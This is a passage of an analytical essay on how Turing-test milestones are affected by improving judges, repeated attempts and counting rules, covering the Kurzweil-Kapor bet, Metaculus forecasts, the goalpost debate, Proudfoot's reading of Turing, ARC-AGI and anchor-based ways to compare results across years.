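So far, researchers have measured only short-term gains. Feedback seems to add five to ten percentage points to a lay judge's accuracy, but nobody has shown that each year's new judges are better than the previous year's, so it is too early to assume a large yearly gain for lay judges. Expert panels may improve faster because their members can pass on what they learn, but measuring this would require results from several successive machines or tests.

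The same calculation applies to an unchanged machine. If it passes with 2 units to spare and judges gain 1 unit a year, it will be level with them after two years and then fall behind. A milestone based on the first pass does not reflect this later change. Kurzweil would win his bet with a pass in 2028 even if better judges easily exposed the same machine in 2030.

### When one success is enough

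Repeated attempts can make a milestone easier even while judges improve. Suppose that each of three judges recognises the machine 70% of the time and that their mistakes are independent. The machine fools at least two of them with probability

3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216

It therefore fails about four trials in five, but it has a 91% chance (1 − 0.784¹⁰) of succeeding at least once in ten.

| Accuracy of each judge | At least one success in one trial | In three trials | In ten trials |
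|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 21.6% | 52% | 91% |
| 80% | 10.4% | 28% | 67% |
| 90% | 2.8% | 8% | 25% |

A machine with ten attempts against judges who are right 90% of the time is more likely to succeed at least once than a machine with one attempt against judges who are right 70% of the time. Someone who looked only at the date of the first success could wrongly conclude that machines had overtaken judges, when the machines had only been given more attempts.

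The Kurzweil-Kapor rules call for at least three trials in a session but don't specify how to combine the results. Ignoring the ranking, the machine that fools two of three judges in 21.6% of trials has a 52% chance of passing a three-trial session if one successful trial is enough, 12% if it needs two, and 1% if it needs all three. The committee could therefore affect the outcome more by choosing how to count successful trials than by choosing better judges.

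The rules do discourage endless attempts. Anyone who calls for an early session has to pay for it or raise the money, and the Long Now Foundation doesn't have to run more than two early sessions if more would be too much work. But two early sessions and a final one would include nine trials. If one success were enough, the same machine would have an 89% chance of passing.

These figures are too high if the trials aren't independent. If a machine has an obvious flaw that every panel finds, the tenth trial will probably go like the first. New judges, new conversations and a new version of the machine all make the results more independent, though the new version may also be better.

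The two Metaculus questions are more exposed to luck because anybody can organise the test. A single demonstration is enough for the general AI question if the site's administrators consider the test well designed. If ten teams each tried once and only the successful team published, the administrators would have no way of knowing about the other nine attempts.

### Whether tougher judges move the goalposts

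Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* starts with a friend of the author who believed AI was already humanlike. He suggested that most people in 1995 would have considered today's systems humanlike or even superhuman. As judges, those people would have known nothing about language models. If their judgment counts, people who now demand a harder test have changed the standard after AI met it.

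In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) also argue that current AI has general intelligence. They criticise hypotheses that "retreat before each new success" as a commitment to permanent scepticism. They don't rely on the Turing test alone. Erika Johnson, of UC San Diego, describes their three levels of evidence. The lowest, the "Turing-test level", requires only basic literacy and adequate conversation, while the next includes gold-medal results in academic olympiads.

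The complaint about moving goalposts is fair when somebody decides that the judges should have been experts only after seeing a machine pass. It is less convincing when the terms were set before the machine passed. Kurzweil and Kapor agreed on two-hour interviews twenty years before ChatGPT came out, so rejecting a five-minute pass in 2025 doesn't change their terms. The informed test on Metaculus is harder to classify because its wording was fixed in advance but sets a standard that changes over time.

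*Turing cycles* (2026) criticises Chen and colleagues for treating "general intelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) as the same thing, and suggests that the bigger problem is the question they ask. Similar slips are common with Turing tests. Manifold's *AGI When?* asks in what year there will be an AI that can pass a high-quality adversarial Turing test, but such an AI could still be unable to run a laboratory or a business.

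Another objection to tougher judges is that they may measure likeness to people instead of intelligence. A very good judge might expose a machine by its rhythm or its choice of anecdotes long after it had become better than people at science. Benjamin Bergen told UC San Diego that the language models in his test won because they made humanlike mistakes, and that this wasn't the mathematical and logical intelligence he thought Turing had in mind. If small mistakes help a machine win, a judge who sees through them hasn't shown that the machine is less intelligent.

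CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026) describes a recent policy article in *Science* that calls for a different approach from asking whether AI can imitate, match or replace a person. According to the article, researchers largely gave up the Turing test as a formal benchmark years ago, but the emphasis on humanlike intelligence still affects discussions of AGI and superintelligence.

*Detecting Androids*, in Philosophy Now, argues that people will always be able to detect an android that other people have designed and built, because some behaviour will give it away. If so, good enough judges would never let a machine pass, however capable it was, and no machine would reach the milestone. The theorems on detecting machine-written text also imply that an ideal judge with unlimited time will find any fixed difference, although real judges in a two-hour interview may well miss a small one.

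People who want tougher judges can reply that a pass against uninformed ones shows very little. *On the Loebner Silver Prize* stresses that the judge in an adversarial test can aim at any weak point the machine has. A machine that fools judges who never found its weak point is indistinguishable from a person only to those judges. The claim that it is indistinguishable in general covers every judge and question, and each better judge tests that same claim more strictly. On this view, tougher judges don't change the standard, and the earlier passes didn't meet it.

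Both sides have a point because they want the test to measure different things. If the aim is to find out whether a machine can impersonate people undetected, tougher judges improve the test. Someone worried about fraud, for example, needs to know whether trained staff can recognise the machine, however intelligent it is. If the aim is to measure intelligence, the value of tougher judges depends on how they catch the machine. Failure to follow a simple story is evidence of weak reasoning, while multiplying large numbers too quickly is only evidence that the machine isn't human. Organisers could ask judges to record which kind of evidence decided their verdict, as the Finnish researchers did for other purposes, and report the two kinds separately.

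### Intelligence in the eye of the judge

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *The Turing Test* describes three views of why success in Turing's game would tell us something about thinking. On the behaviourist view, better judges check behaviour more accurately. On the inductive view, success is evidence that the machine has something like the inner workings of a thinking person. Proudfoot quotes the philosopher James Moor, who held that passing a rigorous test would give good grounds for attributing intelligence. Anyone who agrees should welcome tougher judges, because passing a more rigorous test is stronger evidence.

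The third view, Proudfoot's reading of Turing, is that whether a machine thinks depends partly on how people respond to it. Proudfoot's *An Analysis of Turing's Criterion for 'Thinking'* (2022) argues that this response is part of the concept of intelligence, not merely a sign that the machine behaves in the right way. Her full criterion requires the machine to appear intelligent to an average judge "in the actual world".

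That phrase is meant to rule out purely hypothetical counterexamples, such as a machine that finds every reply in an impossibly large table. It doesn't specify a year, so a machine can stop meeting the condition as average judges learn. Anyone who objects to this could specify the average judge of a given year. Similarly, one might define red by how things look to people now, so that tomatoes would still be red if everybody's eyesight changed. The choice of year would be arbitrary, but results from different years would at least refer to the same kind of observer.

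Under this reading, the interrogator has to be average, so experts have no special authority. A machine that failed Metaculus's informed test could still satisfy Proudfoot's criterion by impressing ordinary people. The outcome of the bet could depend on which judges the committee picks.

Judges may also change their minds about a machine's intelligence without getting better at telling it from a human. Turing said in 1952 that once people can see cause and effect working in a brain, they regard it as "unimaginative donkey-work" rather than thinking. Somebody who has read that language models predict words might stop calling them intelligent but still mistake one for a person in conversation. A Turing test would not detect this change of opinion, because its judges decide only who is human.

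### Replacing the tasks when machines master them

ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle benchmarks, has a different kind of moving standard, because its makers have released new puzzles as machines have mastered the older ones. The computer scientist François Chollet designed the first version with puzzles that were hard for machines but that people could solve without specialist knowledge. In October 2026, forecasters on Metaculus expected the best score on the second version to reach 96.5% before 2027.

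The third version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026. People can solve all of its tasks, but the best of the leading AI models initially scored about 0.5%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark. Newer models have since scored far higher.

These scores are easier to compare than Turing test results because each version uses its own fixed set of tasks, so a rise in scores on one version can't come from a change of judges or from judges asking easier questions. Scores drop sharply when the makers introduce a new version, but the new name makes clear that the test has changed. A Turing test can change just as much from one year to the next while keeping the same name.

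Even when a benchmark's tasks are fixed, a model's score can depend on the harness, the software that connects the model to the tasks. Turing test results also depend on the setup. GPT-4.5 did far better with a persona prompt than without one.

Chollet has also proposed a criterion for ending the series. In his view, machines will have reached general intelligence when nobody can come up with tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI, which in terms of the earlier formula means tasks on which nearly all people succeed and machines often fail. This milestone takes the task designers' learning into account, since they can use everything they have discovered about how machines fail.

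Chollet's criterion has an advantage over an adversarial Turing test as a measure of ability because it doesn't penalise a machine for answering too well. The machine doesn't need to hide its knowledge of obscure facts or pretend to be bad at maths. But nobody can prove that there are no tasks left that are easy for people and hard for machines. If designers find none in six months, there may be none left, or the designers may have failed to think of one. The finding would mean more if they reported how many people had searched and for how long, and tried each new task on both people and machines.

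### Making results from different years comparable

Organisers can enter some of the same machines, unchanged, in every test. They already use ELIZA to check whether judges are paying attention, but it is too unlike modern systems to be the only fixed machine. A stored copy of LLaMa-3.1 with its persona would also be useful. GPT-4.5 can't be used because OpenAI has withdrawn it.

Researchers can also use an anchor to correct a new machine's result for changes in the judges. Suppose that in 2026 a new machine wins 50% of its three-party games and the anchor wins 40%. In 2028 the newest machine again wins 50%, but the anchor wins only 25% because the judges have improved, which halves its odds of winning from 2:3 to 1:3. If the judges' improvement also halved the 2028 machine's odds, that machine would have had odds of 2:1 against the 2026 judges and would have won 67% of its games.

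Judges' improvement probably won't hurt every machine equally. Familiarity with ChatGPT may help judges recognise one machine and mislead them about another, so organisers need several anchors from different generations. They would also have to update the anchors' knowledge of the news and keep their transcripts private, or judges could learn to recognise the anchors themselves. About 150 games at each date would give an 80% chance of detecting a large fall in an anchor's pass rate, such as from 40% to 25%.

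Dated panels would help too. An organiser would recruit judges the same way each year, record their experience with AI and have them all play against the anchors. But a 2026 panel can't be reproduced in 2030, because people can't forget what they have learned in between. A machine judge can stay the same, so researchers could also store a copy of a trained model and have it read transcripts from later tests, as a second comparison alongside the human verdicts. They would have to keep the copy secret so that developers couldn't train their machines to fool it.

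Results would also be more informative if organisers reported them separately by interview length and judge skill. Current results cover lay judges after 5 and 15 minutes, but not expert judges after two hours. Skill is better measured by how well judges do against the anchors than by their job titles, since an expert may waste the time on small talk. A milestone could then require a new machine to win half its games against judges who recognise a stored copy of LLaMa-3.1 at least 90% of the time. The required skill level would stay the same from year to year, though judges might need more practice to reach it in some years than in others.

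This would hold the standard fairly steady as long as judges don't learn the anchor's particular quirks. A judge who practises only against LLaMa-3.1 might recognise it 90% of the time but not know how to detect a newer model. Organisers could guard against this by announcing in advance that they will use one of several anchors, without saying which.

Limiting the number of attempts makes a machine less likely to pass by luck. Organisers could also register each attempt before it begins, publish the failures and state how many successes they require. But with a limit of three attempts, the machine in the earlier example still has a 52% chance of at least one success. Larger panels reduce the effect of luck further. If 100 judges are each independently right 70% of the time, the chance that a machine fools at least half of them is less than one in ten thousand.

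Large panels take a lot of time when the interviews are long. On the bet's schedule, one trial with 100 judges would need 800 hours of interviews, compared with 24 hours for three judges. Cutting each interview to 15 minutes would reduce the 100-judge total to 100 hours, but it would give judges less time to find a question that works.
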